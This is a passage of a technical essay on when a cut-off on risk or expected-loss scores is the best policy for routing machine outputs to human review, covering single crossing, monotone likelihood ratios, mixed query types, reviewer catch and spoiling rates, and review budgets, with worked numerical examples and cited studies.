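### Why averaging keeps a single change of sign

The same property answers the question about V(s). Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, gives the general result for choices that depend on an unknown state, and for two actions the proof is short. Suppose v(r) is negative below r₀ and positive above it. Take two scores s < s′ and let ℓ(r) = p(r | s′) / p(r | s), the factor by which the higher score changes the probability of risk r. With a monotone likelihood ratio, ℓ(r) never falls as r rises. Then

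V(s′) = Σ v(r) ℓ(r) p(r | s) ≥ ℓ(r₀) Σ v(r) p(r | s) = ℓ(r₀) V(s)

The inequality holds term by term. Above r₀, the value is positive and ℓ(r) is at least ℓ(r₀), so replacing ℓ(r) with ℓ(r₀) cannot increase the gain. Below r₀, the value is negative and ℓ(r) is at most ℓ(r₀), so the replacement cannot reduce the loss. If every risk is possible at every score, then ℓ(r₀) is positive, so V(s′) is positive whenever V(s) is. Both parts of the single-crossing definition follow.

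A rise in average risk would not be enough for this proof. Suppose review is worth −10 at low risk, −30 at medium risk and +40 at high risk. This is single crossing, despite the dip at medium risk, because the value changes sign only once, from negative to positive. If the probabilities of low, medium and high risk at some score are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, review is worth +1 on average at that score.

| Probabilities of low, medium and high risk | Change from the starting score | Average value of review |
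|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | none | +1 |
| 0.28, 0.22, 0.50 | medium becomes twice as likely relative to low, and high three times | +10.6 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | some low-risk queries become medium-risk | −5 |

Both changes raise the average risk by moving probability only towards higher risk. But only the change in the second row satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property. The other makes medium risk more likely relative to high risk, so the dip at medium risk brings the average below zero.

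In *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, Bhatt (2025) summarises Athey's conditions for higher signals to lead to higher actions. This holds for every single-crossing payoff if and only if the signals have a monotone likelihood ratio, and for every set of signals with that property if and only if the payoff is single crossing. An organisation that knows its own v(r) can rely on a weaker condition, because it has only one payoff to consider. If it trusts the basic model, it only has to check that average risk rises with the score. The monotone likelihood ratio condition protects it when it is confident about where v(r) changes sign but much less confident about the shape of v(r).

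### A score in the wrong order

Suppose 5% of results are harmful, in the sense that each would cause the full loss if nobody reviewed it. Harmful results get scores 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and harmless ones with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The likelihood ratios are 0.8, 0.22 and 10, so the ratio falls before it rises. With the usual costs (an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and the catch rate is 0.8), 10,000 queries look like this:

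| Score | Harmful results | Harmless results | Posterior risk | Total value of reviewing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4,750 | 4.0% | +61,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 4,275 | 1.2% | −46,500 |
| 3 | 250 | 475 | 34% | +185,500 |

The break-even risk is 2.5%, so the best policy is to review scores 1 and 3 and skip score 2, which gains 246,500. A cut-off on the score can't skip score 2 while still reviewing score 1. The best cut-off is to review everything, which gains 200,000, or 19% less. Reviewing only score 3 gains 185,500.

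Two common checks would not reveal the problem and would make the score look sound. The first compares average scores, which are 2.1 for harmful results and 1.55 for harmless ones. The second compares the shares that reach each possible cut-off. Of the harmful results, 60% score at least 2 and 50% score 3, compared with 50% and 5% of the harmless ones.

How much the disorder matters depends on the base rate. If fewer than about 3.1% of all results are harmful, only score 3 has a posterior above 2.5%, and a cut-off is optimal. If more than about 10.3% are harmful, every score has a posterior above 2.5%. If an organisation's base rate moves into the range between these two figures, its cut-off rule is no longer the best policy, even though neither the score nor the costs have changed.

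An outsider would also struggle to detect the disorder from decisions alone. Bhatt studies an observer who knows how often each action follows each state but sees neither the signal nor the payoffs. Such data are consistent with some single-crossing payoff and some well-ordered signal if and only if higher actions are relatively more common in higher states. An auditor with records of reviews and later outcomes would therefore check that harmful results were sent to review at least as often as harmless ones. The best policy in the example passes easily, sending 90% of harmful results to review and 55% of harmless ones. It passes despite the disorder in the organisation's own score because the test only checks whether some well-ordered signal could explain the decisions.

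### Relabelling the scores

The organisation can correct this by replacing each score with its posterior risk. Score 2 becomes 1.2%, score 1 becomes 4.0% and score 3 becomes 34%. A cut-off of 2.5% on the new score then gives the best policy. In the basic model, this works for any score. If v(r) is not a straight line, the organisation should replace each score with V(s) instead.

The reordering also makes the score better at ranking harmful results above harmless ones. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless result, the harmful one ranks higher 66% of the time on the original score and 79% of the time on the relabelled one, counting each tie as half.

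The usual recalibration methods would not produce this improvement, because they fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. One of them, isotonic regression, merges neighbouring scores whose observed frequencies are out of order. Here it would combine scores 1 and 2 into one group with 250 harmful results among 9,275 queries, or 2.7%. Since that is above 2.5%, the organisation would review everything. Reviewing everything is the best cut-off rule on the original score, but it costs 46,500 more than the best policy.

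Relabelling needs known outcomes at every score, including scores that the organisation doesn't normally review. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) studies a similar lack of outcomes in a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The ministry scored 293 villages and built primary schools in 132 selected from the top of the ranking. Comparing villages just above and just below the cut-off gives a credible estimate of a school's effect only at the cut-off. To judge whether the next 20% of villages should get schools too, Yata had to assume a limit on how quickly enrolment can change with the score. Over a plausible range of that limit, the expansion would not be cost-effective.

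This problem is harder for an organisation that reviews only score 3. Knowing a limit on how quickly risk changes from one score to the next would not tell it that risk rises again at score 1. It can learn this only from outcomes at scores 1 and 2, and small samples are unreliable when harm is rare. With 100 checked results at each score, there is an 11% chance that score 2 shows three or more harmful results and so appears to need review, and a 23% chance that score 1 shows two or fewer and so appears not to need it.

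If harm becomes more common but the scores are distributed as before among harmful results and among harmless ones, the likelihood ratios stay the same. The new order of 2, 1, 3 therefore still holds, but the posteriors change. At a base rate of 10%, they are 2.4%, 8.2% and 53%.

### Hidden types of query

Even if the value of review is single crossing for each kind of query, it may not be single crossing for a mixture of kinds. Suppose a system handles calculations, which reviewers can recheck, and forecasts, which nobody can verify in time to correct them, and the organisation sees each query's score but not its type.

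| Score | Value of review, calculations | Value of review, forecasts | Value of review, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 2 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Review is worthwhile from score 2 upwards for calculations, but never for forecasts. Both columns satisfy single crossing, but when the two are mixed equally, the best policy is to review only cases with score 2.

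Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, found the exact condition that prevents this. Let f and g be the values of review for two types, each of them single crossing. They satisfy *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, at every score s where f(s) > 0 > g(s),

−g(s) / f(s) ≥ −g(s′) / f(s′) for every higher score s′

and if the same holds with f and g exchanged. Quah and Strulovici proved that every mixture of the two types is single crossing if and only if this condition holds.

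The ratio is how many queries of the type that gains from review are needed for each query of the other type for review to break even. In the example it is 3/5 at score 2 and 3/1 at score 3. Review therefore breaks even at score 2 when calculations make up 37.5% of the queries, and at score 3 when they make up 75%. The condition fails because the ratio rises with the score. If the share of calculations is between those two figures, the best policy is to review score 2 and skip score 3. Below 37.5% the organisation should review nothing, and above 75% a cut-off at score 2 is optimal.

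The same reasoning proves this. Suppose there are α calculations for every forecast, and review is worthwhile at some score where it benefits only calculations. Then α is at least the ratio at that score. If the ratio never rises, α is also at least the ratio at every higher score, so review is worthwhile there too. If the ratio rises between two scores, any α between the two ratios gives a mixture that is positive at the lower score and negative at the higher one.

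If the value of review never falls as the score rises for either type, the condition always holds, because a sum of functions that never fall also never falls. In the example, the problem comes from the value of reviewing calculations, which falls from 5 to 1. Reviewing forecasts loses the same amount at every score, so including them has the same effect as raising the cost of review.

The value may fall for one type as long as the other type's loss shrinks fast enough. Quah and Strulovici give the pair f(s) = s² + 1 and g(s) = s³. Between s = −2 and s = −1, f falls from 5 to 2, but the loss on g shrinks from 8 to 1, so the ratio of loss to value drops from 1.6 to 0.5. For three or more types, it is enough that every pair satisfies the condition. Checking only neighbouring pairs is not enough, because e^(−s) and g each satisfy the condition with f but not with each other.

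### The link to risk aversion

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, connect this condition to an older idea in economics, that of one person being more risk-averse than another. She is more risk-averse if she takes a sure outcome over a gamble whenever the other person does. They study payoffs that depend on a parameter, and find when a higher parameter always makes the decision maker more risk-averse in this sense. The two requirements are that the payoff difference between any two outcomes is single crossing in the parameter, and that, for each sure outcome, the differences between it and the alternatives satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

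Reviewing a query of unknown type has the same structure. If the payoff from review is zero for every type, review is the sure outcome and skipping it is a gamble on the type. At score 2, skipping saves 3 if the query is a forecast and loses 5 if it is a calculation. At score 3, it still saves 3 but loses only 1. The gamble is more attractive at the higher score, so the organisation acts as if it becomes less risk-averse as the score rises. A cut-off that works for every mixture of types requires it to act as if it becomes more risk-averse.

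Curello and colleagues prove the link both from Quah and Strulovici's 2012 theorem and from a 1964 theorem by the economist John Pratt, which compares the same ratios of gains to losses. They also restore a requirement missing from the formal statement of the 2012 theorem, that each type's function must itself be single crossing. Their result explains the condition but doesn't relax it, so an organisation still has to check the same ratios. Choi and Smith (2017) had already shown that Quah and Strulovici's condition is equivalent to *total positivity of order two*, a property from Karlin's work that also underlies the monotone likelihood ratio.

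### Features of real scores that threaten the condition

So far the mixture of types has been the same at every score, but Quah and Strulovici also allow it to change. In the simplest case, the value of review rises both with the score and along some ordering of the types. The average is then single crossing if types higher in that ordering become relatively more common as the score rises. This is the monotone likelihood ratio condition again, applied to types.

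Unfamiliar inputs can reverse this pattern. A scoring model trained on past errors has no examples of errors on a new kind of document. It may give such documents low scores simply because they have little in common with the errors in its training data. The figures below are invented, with the usual costs:

| Score | Risk, familiar inputs | Risk, unfamiliar inputs | Share unfamiliar | Average risk | Value of review |
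|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 8% | 40% | 3.8% | +10.4 |
| Medium | 2% | 10% | 2% | 2.2% | −2.7 |
| High | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6.2% | +29.4 |

Risk rises with the score for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a cut-off would be optimal for either group alone. But when the two groups share a queue, review is worthwhile at low and high scores and not at medium ones. Relabelling the three scores would restore a cut-off, but detecting unfamiliar inputs would help more. The organisation could then review all unfamiliar inputs, and familiar ones only at high scores. At low scores, this raises the gain from 10.4 to 17.6 per query, because reviewers no longer check familiar inputs with a risk of 1%.

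Unequal spread causes a similar problem. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for harmless results, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 for harmful ones. Very low scores are then also a sign of harm, because harmless results rarely get them. If 5% of results are harmful, the posterior probability of harm is below 2.5% only for scores between about −0.95 and 0.28, so the best policy is to review results at both ends. A single cut-off at 0.28 would miss the harmful results below −0.95, which are about a sixth of all harmful results.

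Missing data can disturb the order if the software fills gaps with a default that produces a low or middling score. An earlier filter can also disturb it. If another system has already blocked the most obviously harmful results, the remaining high scores may be mostly false alarms. Rounding scores or grouping them into bands is safer, because merging neighbouring values preserves a monotone likelihood ratio.

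Scores may also differ in how precise they are. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, study the choice of units with large true payoffs when each estimate has its own known error. In one of their models the true payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. If selecting a unit costs k and its estimate has standard error σ, the best threshold on the estimate is

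k + (σ²/τ²)(k − m)

Suppose the score estimates the gross benefit of review in money, a review costs 20, and true benefits have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is 22.5 for an estimate with a standard error of 10 and 60 for one with a standard error of 40. A precise estimate of 25 therefore justifies a review, because the expected benefit is 22, but a noisy estimate of 40 does not, because the expected benefit is only 16. The noisier estimate is weaker evidence about the query, so the expected benefit stays closer to the average of 10. If the average benefit exceeded the cost, noisy estimates would need a lower threshold than precise ones.

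These thresholds depend on a model of how true payoffs vary, and Chen and colleagues warn that a wrong model can lead to worse selections. They instead estimate each candidate rule's payoff directly from the noisy estimates and choose the rule with the highest estimated payoff. This method doesn't need a correct model of the true payoffs, but it does require the estimates to have normal errors of known size. If the candidates include the rule of selecting whenever the estimate exceeds the cost, the chosen rule should do no worse than that rule in large samples.

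Precision and unfamiliarity could both enter the decision as further scores. The natural extension is then a single cut-off on a weighted sum of scores, and *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2026) shows why this rule is special. If a directional form of single crossing must hold for all lotteries, then under regularity conditions preferences are either effectively one-dimensional or affine. For two actions, this means a straight boundary between them.

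## When higher risk does not mean more benefit from review

Even if an organisation knew the true risk of every query, it might have no good cut-off on risk, because the value of review may fall as risk rises. The basic model rules this out by assuming that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every risk level, that every error does equal harm, and that reviewers never damage a correct result. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which ones a cut-off depends on.

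### Reviewers who miss more errors on harder queries

Queries that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. In an extreme case the catch rate is 1 − r, so reviewers catch nearly every error on the easiest queries and almost none on the hardest. The value of review is then

v(r) = r(1 − r)L − c

With an error cost of 1,000 and a review cost of 90, review pays only when the risk is between 10% and 90%:

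| Task risk | Catch rate | Loss prevented by review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47.5 | −42.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 210 | +120 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 | +160 |
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 47.5 | −42.5 |

Review prevents the same loss at 5% risk as at 95%, because there are few errors to catch at 5% and the reviewer misses nearly all of the many errors at 95%. Skipping review at 95% doesn't make the result safe to use, and an organisation that can block results should probably block it.

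How much a cut-off loses here depends on how the queries' risks are distributed. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best policy gains 85.3 per query and the best cut-off gains 81.0, only 5% less. If half of the queries have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 95%, the best policy gains 60 per query and the best cut-off gains 38.75.

The loss prevented by review can keep rising with risk even as the catch rate falls. It is proportional to risk times catch rate, so it falls between two levels of risk only if the catch rate shrinks by a larger factor than the risk grows. When risk doubles from 20% to 40%, the catch rate has to drop by more than half. Between 60% and 90%, risk grows by a factor of only 1.5, so a drop in the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.5 is enough. The loss prevented is therefore most likely to fall at the top of the range. If the catch rate declines in a straight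 line from 0.8 at zero risk, it has to end below 0.4 before the loss prevented falls anywhere.

Even then, a cut-off may still be optimal if reviews are cheap. Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line from 0.8 at zero risk to 0.1 at certain error. The loss prevented peaks at about 229, when the risk is 57%, then falls to 100 at certain error. If a review costs 20, its value stays positive as the risk rises to 100%, so a cut-off is optimal. If it costs 150, review is worthwhile only when the risk is between about 24% and 91%.

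There are reasons to expect catch rates to fall as risk rises. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do AI safety research, their errors will become harder to catch as they take on tasks that are harder to verify. Training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges, and the remaining errors may not resemble the ones people make. If machines also make the most errors on tasks that are hard to verify, the catch rate will fall with risk. This argument is based on mechanisms and does not include measurements of catch rates at different levels of risk.

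Other evidence suggests the opposite pattern. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a study of how to govern AI output where errors are expensive, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so reviewers could have low catch rates where risk is low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that checked AI drafts about company accounts and was told how often the drafts contained errors. Over 120 reviews, doubling the stated error rate led the model to look up about 1.5 more lines, out of the nine needed to check everything. The test doesn't show how people behave, but a human reviewer who sees a warning may well check more carefully.

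If the catch rate rises with risk, single crossing still holds, because both increases raise the value of review. A low catch rate near the break-even point only raises the cut-off. Low rates are realistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### Reviewers who spoil correct results

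Reviewers also change results that were right. Let k be the *spoiling rate*, the probability that a review turns a correct result into a wrong one. A correct result comes up with probability 1 − r, so if a spoiled result costs as much as any other error, the value of review is

v(r) = drL − k(1 − r)L − c

This is positive when r exceeds (c/L + k)/(d + k). In the running example, a spoiling rate of 2% raises the cut-off from 2.5% to about 4.9%.

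The effect is large because most results near the cut-off are correct. Of 1,000 queries with a risk of 2.5%, about 25 are wrong and 975 are right. Reviewers correct 20 of the wrong ones and introduce errors into 19 or 20 of the right ones. The organisation spends 20,000 on reviews and ends up with almost as many errors as before.

| Spoiling rate | Cut-off if an error costs 1,000 | Cut-off if an error costs 10,000 | Cut-off if reviews were free |
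|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The last column gives a lower limit on the cut-off. With a spoiling rate of 2%, reviewing a query with a risk below 2.4% does harm, even if the review is free and an error is very expensive. An organisation can't justify reviews below this limit by pointing to the cost of an error, as it could for almost any query without spoiling, because the reviewer's own errors cost just as much.

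Spoiling at a constant rate moves the cut-off but preserves single crossing. The value of review is still a straight line in r, and its slope rises from 800 to 820 because there are fewer correct results to spoil at higher risks.

Lonkar's constant error probability after review is a special case of this model. The probability of an error after review is (1 − d)r + k(1 − r), which equals k at every level of risk if k = 1 − d. The reviewer is then equally likely to be wrong whether or not the machine was right, as one might expect of someone who redoes the task without relying on the machine's answer. The cut-off becomes c/L + k, which is Lonkar's formula.

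The three descriptions of a reviewer agree at low risk and diverge at high risk. The table shows the loss that a review prevents when an error costs 1,000:

| Task risk | Constant catch rate of 0.8 | Constant error probability of 0.5% after review | Catch rate of 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32 | 35 | 38 |
| 30% | 240 | 295 | 210 |
| 60% | 480 | 595 | 240 |
| 95% | 760 | 945 | 47.5 |

An organisation that has measured its reviewers mainly on low-risk queries can't tell which description fits those reviewers. Lonkar's constant is plausible when the reviewer can check the answer independently, for example against a legible original document. It is much less plausible when a blurred scan misleads both the software and the reviewer, and Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to allow for correlated errors.

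Single crossing can fail when reviewers spoil correct results more often on harder queries. Suppose reviewers fix 80% of wrong results and spoil 2% of correct ones when the risk is 10%, but fix only 30% and spoil 40% when the risk is 50%. At the usual costs, the value of review is +42 at the lower risk and −70 at the higher one. The reviewers lack the skill to handle the riskier queries, where they do more harm than good even before counting the cost of their time.

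### Spoiling by language-model reviewers

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured spoiling directly, though the reviewers were language models, not people. An agent had to choose, from seven policies, the one with the lowest total loss to everyone that still respected a limit protecting one party. A second model reviewed the choice with the same information, and its recommendation became final. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each reviewed 96 proposals that were already optimal, and each replaced 85 of them with a worse policy.

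In an easier version of the task, where only one policy stayed within the limit, Qwen spoiled 8 of 96 correct proposals and Mistral spoiled 5. The spoiling rate rose from 5–8% to 89% when the reviewers had to compare several permissible options. Two versions of an artificial task don't establish a general rule, but they show that spoiling can depend heavily on difficulty.

Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen now spoiled none of 48 correct proposals, but it also retained 19 of 48 that broke the limit. Mistral spoiled all 48 correct proposals. The same instruction can therefore have opposite effects on two reviewers, and an instruction that lowers the spoiling rate may also lower the catch rate.

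In a further test, the models reviewed their own proposals, with no planted errors. Of Qwen's 96 proposals, 8 were optimal. Its reviews corrected 2 of the other 88 and spoiled 7 of the 8. By the formula for free reviews, k/(d + k), where k is the share of optimal proposals spoiled and d is the share of the others corrected, review would help only if more than 97.5% of the proposals were wrong, but 91.7% were. Mistral started with 4 optimal proposals, corrected 6 of the other 92 and spoiled all 4. Its break-even point was 93.9% and its actual error rate was 95.8%, so review helped slightly. These rates are rough because there were so few optimal proposals, but they show that a high spoiling rate can make review harmful even when nearly all proposals are wrong.

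Limiting what a reviewer may change is an alternative to limiting which queries get a review. Ali tested a gate that accepted a replacement only if the reviewer correctly documented a broken limit and proposed a repair that respected it. The gate protected every optimal proposal by design. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, it stopped the reviewer from spoiling 59% of optimal proposals for Qwen and 41% for Mistral. It also blocked improvements to 51% and 88%, respectively, of the proposals that respected the limits but were not the best available. Such a gate suits errors that a simple check can prove, but it blocks too many improvements where good review depends on judgement.

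### Errors with different costs

The cost of an error often varies far more than the catch rate. In Lonkar's framework, the importance of a field depends on how the organisation uses it. A wrong date may be a minor problem in a search index and a critical one when it sets a filing deadline. With the usual review cost and catch rate, the cut-offs for different fields can be far apart:

| Field | Cost of an error | Cut-off on task risk |
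|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | 100 | 25% |
| Invoice date | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Payee's account number | 20,000 | 0.125% |

Using one cut-off for all three types can send the wrong fields to review. Suppose notes are often handwritten and have risks between 5% and 20%, while account numbers are clearly printed and have risks between 0.2% and 1%. Every account number is then worth reviewing, but none of the notes are. An organisation that works down a single list from highest risk to lowest will check all the notes before it reaches the first account number. The value of review is single crossing within each type, but not across the whole list.

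Separate cut-offs solve this problem, and so does a single cut-off on the expected loss, rL. In the running example, a review is worthwhile when rL exceeds c/d, which is 25. A note with a risk of 10% has an expected loss of 10 and an account number with a risk of 0.5% has an expected loss of 100, so only the account number should be reviewed. Either method needs little extra information, because the organisation usually knows the type of a query before it decides whether to review it. Lonkar recommends fixing the importance of each field before anyone looks at test results, so that nobody can adjust the weights to make a system look better.

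A cut-off on expected loss still assumes that reviews take the same time and work equally well for every type. If account numbers take a minute to check and notes take ten, or if reviewers catch wrong digits more often than wrong summaries, the organisation has to weigh the loss each review is expected to prevent against the time it takes.

### Comparing the machine's loss with the human's

Research on dividing work uses a threshold on the machine's expected loss minus the person's. This rule avoids modelling catch and spoiling rates separately, because the person's expected loss already includes missed errors, spoiled results and the cost of each mistake. When the catch rate is 1 − r, a result with a risk of 95% has an expected loss of 950 without review and 902.5 with it. The difference of 47.5 is less than the review cost of 90, so the rule does not send the query for review, and it needs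 no special exception for high risks.

Raghu and colleagues tried this in 2019 on the retinal photographs described earlier. For each image, they measured the chance of a doctor's error as the share of individual doctors whose grade differed from the grade a group agreed on after discussion. Doctors were less likely to err than the grading algorithm on about 5% of the images. To find these images without knowing the right answer, they trained one neural network to predict where doctors would err and another to predict where the algorithm would. Ranking images by the true difference between the two chances of error lowered the error rate much further than ranking them by the predicted difference, which suggests that the difference was hard to predict.

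Two years later, Okati and colleagues added the question of how to train the machine. Once people handle some of the cases, the machine no longer needs to do well on them. In a simulation with 72 data points and artificial experts who were more accurate in some regions than in others, the average squared errors were:

| Model | Who decides which cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to handle every case | The model decides all of them | 0.0053 |
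| Trained to handle every case | Best division for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained to share the work | Best division for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained to share the work | Division designed for the earlier model | 0.0031 |

Dividing the work removed more than half of the loss, and retraining the model for its share removed more than half of what remained. In the last row, keeping the old division after retraining more than tripled the loss, because the retrained model was better at its own share of the work but much worse elsewhere. Any organisation with a fixed cut-off runs this risk, since a review rule fitted to one version of a system can be wrong for the next, even if the next is an improvement.

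Okati and colleagues also tested the method on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. Their method reached the lowest error of those they compared on both datasets, with people allowed to take up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies. They counted the label chosen by most of the human labellers as correct, so a person made an error only by disagreeing with the majority. This favours people and may partly explain why the best results came from giving them such large shares.

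Both studies measured people who worked without seeing the machine's answer. A reviewer usually starts from the machine's draft, which may help them find the right answer or lead them to accept a wrong one. An organisation that wants to use this method for review has to measure the human loss when reviewers can see the draft.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) extends this work to safety monitoring, where a classifier that uses little compute screens inputs and can pass them to a second model that uses more. It trains a third model to predict the *delegation value*, which is the probability the second model assigns to the correct class minus the probability the classifier assigns to it. When this value is negative, passing the input on lowers the probability given to the correct class. A risk score alone can't represent this because it is never negative.

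### Ease of correction

Park and colleagues' benchmark isolates one of these differences, how easy an error is to correct. Its answers concern financial reports and scientific claims, and the wrong ones contain five types of error. The researchers scored each type for ease of correction. A wrong figure scores 1.00, because the reviewer can replace it from the cited table. An overstated claim scores 0.09, because the evidence may show that the claim is too broad without showing how to reword it.

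The risk ranking selected almost as many wrong answers as the value ranking, but far fewer that could be corrected using the evidence. The value ranking sent 93% of the wrong figures to review and none of the overstated claims.

The value ranking did worse when Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by the severity of its error. It left 66.8% of the total weight unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk ranking, because many of the severe errors were hard to repair. The main comparison gives credit only for repairs. If reviewers can withdraw a wrong answer without repairing it, the risk ranking would do about as well as the value ranking by number of errors and better by severity. The order of review should therefore depend partly on what reviewers are allowed to do with an error.

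The result also depends on scores that the researchers set by hand. When they raised both components of the ease-of-correction score by 0.2, the value ranking lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% under the risk ranking. Random changes of up to 0.3 left the value ranking ahead in 84.3% of trials. The benchmark shows that ease of correction can matter a great deal, but an organisation would need to measure it with its own reviewers before using it to rank answers.

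### Value of support for AI agents

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that produces an answer and then either keeps it or seeks support, which may be a person, a tool or more information. They base this choice on the *value of support*, the probability that support would materially improve the answer. The agent should ask as rarely as possible while limiting *missed support*, the share of cases where support would have helped but the agent acted alone.

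Under the best policy, the agent asks for support when the value of support exceeds a threshold, and chooses at random at the threshold if necessary. Every request counts the same, but a request with a value of 0.6 prevents 0.6 missed cases on average, while one with a value of 0.2 prevents 0.2. To meet the limit with the fewest requests, the agent should therefore start with the highest values and stop once it has met the limit.

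In practice, the agent learns whether support would have helped only when it asks. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have the agent ask with a small probability even when its score is below the threshold. It uses the results to adjust the threshold and, in some versions, to improve the score. The long-run share of missed support stays close to the chosen limit even if the score is poor. A poor score leads to more requests instead of more missed cases, so scores can be compared fairly by the number of requests they produce at the same limit.

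The researchers compared scores on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, testing Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini on each task. For each pair of task and model, they limited the share of missed cases to the share the model missed when it decided for itself whether to ask. Scores learned from a numerical representation of the input needed fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 pairs. A threshold on the model's confidence alone was unreliable. With the same small model, it led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in household planning but far more in questions about tables. Stronger models might be better at judging when they need help.

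This definition of value ignores the harm that support can do. In the tasks with a single right answer, a case counts as 1 if support turns a wrong answer into a right one and as 0 otherwise, so making a right answer wrong counts the same as changing nothing. Suppose that on one kind of query, support would correct 30% of answers and spoil 40%, and that on another it would correct 20% and spoil none. The first kind has the higher value, at 0.3 against 0.2, even though asking for support on it makes the results worse overall. Kiyani and colleagues mention that a continuous measure could replace the yes-or-no one, but it would have to allow negative values to fix this problem.

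### When plain risk is good enough

Risk is easier to estimate than the value of review. An organisation can estimate risk from the machine's output and the correct answers, but to estimate value it also has to know what a reviewer would have done with each result. That varies between reviewers, and there is no record of it for results that nobody reviewed. A precise estimate of risk may therefore rank queries better than a poor estimate of value.

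Ranking queries by risk can also give nearly the same order as ranking them by benefit from review, because risk tends to vary much more than the catch rate. If risks range from 0.1% to 50% and catch rates from 0.4 to 0.9, the highest risk is 500 times the lowest, while the highest catch rate is only 2.25 times the lowest. If every error also does the same harm and every review takes the same resources, two queries can change order only if their risks differ by less than a factor of 2.25.

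The mistakes that remain are small. In the running example, catch rates between 0.4 and 0.9 put the break-even risk between 2.2% and 5%, so a cut-off of 2.5% can give the wrong decision only for queries with a risk in that range. The worst mistake is to review a query with a risk of 2.5% and a catch rate of 0.4, which loses 10. As long as reviews are unlimited and reviewers introduce no errors, a review wastes at most its cost of 20, even if reviewers catch nothing.

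The experiments partly support this reply. Raghu and colleagues also ranked images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which takes no extra training to produce. Using this ranking alone was better than leaving every image to the algorithm or to the doctors. It identified 35% of the images as a group on which the algorithm made no errors, compared with 44% when images were ranked by the predicted difference between human and machine. In the experiments by Okati and colleagues, the best policy mostly gave people the cases with the highest machine loss. But the confidence scores that Kiyani and colleagues tested were too erratic to trust without a check, and a model's confidence is often the only risk score an organisation has.

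The argument that the mistakes are small fails when the loss from an error varies widely between queries. An error in an account number can cause 200 times the loss of an error in a note, which can easily outweigh the difference in risk. The size of the loss is also the easiest factor to include, because it depends mostly on the type of query. Ranking by expected loss instead of risk is therefore worthwhile in most organisations that handle more than one type. Estimating the catch rate for each query is harder to justify when reviews are cheap and plentiful.

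Spoiling rates are usually low, but they deserve attention because a spoiled result causes harm beyond the cost of the review. If an error costs 10,000 and a reviewer spoils 5% of correct results, spoiling adds an expected loss of almost 500 to each review of a query that was nearly certain to be right. An organisation can estimate the spoiling rate by including results it knows to be correct among those it sends to reviewers.

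## Limited reviewer time

So far we have assumed that an organisation can always add one more review for 20. In practice, it has a limited number of reviewers with limited time. Their time is also expensive. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, according to a McKinsey figure repeated in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive of a database company.

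### A budget of reviews

Suppose reviewers can handle at most B queries a day. The organisation now wants the largest possible Σ x_i v_i with Σ x_i no greater than B. The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price μ ≥ 0 on each unit of the scarce resource. For any choice of reviews within the limit,

Σ x_i v_i ≤ Σ x_i (v_i − μ) + μB

because the right-hand side is larger by μ times the number of unused reviews. The right-hand side is largest when people review exactly the queries with v_i above μ. If that rule uses all B reviews, the two sides are equal, and no other choice within the limit does better.

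A review with a value above μ has a gross benefit above c + μ. The budget therefore has the same effect as a higher cost of review, and in the basic model the cut-off rises from c/(dL) to (c + μ)/(dL). Economists call μ the *shadow price* of a review because it is what one more review would be worth.

With the usual costs, a day's 10,000 queries might look like this:

| Task risk | Queries | Value of each review | Reviews if time is unlimited | Reviews if the limit is 1,000 |
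|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 2,500 | +12 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | +60 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 30% | 500 | +220 | 500 | 500 |

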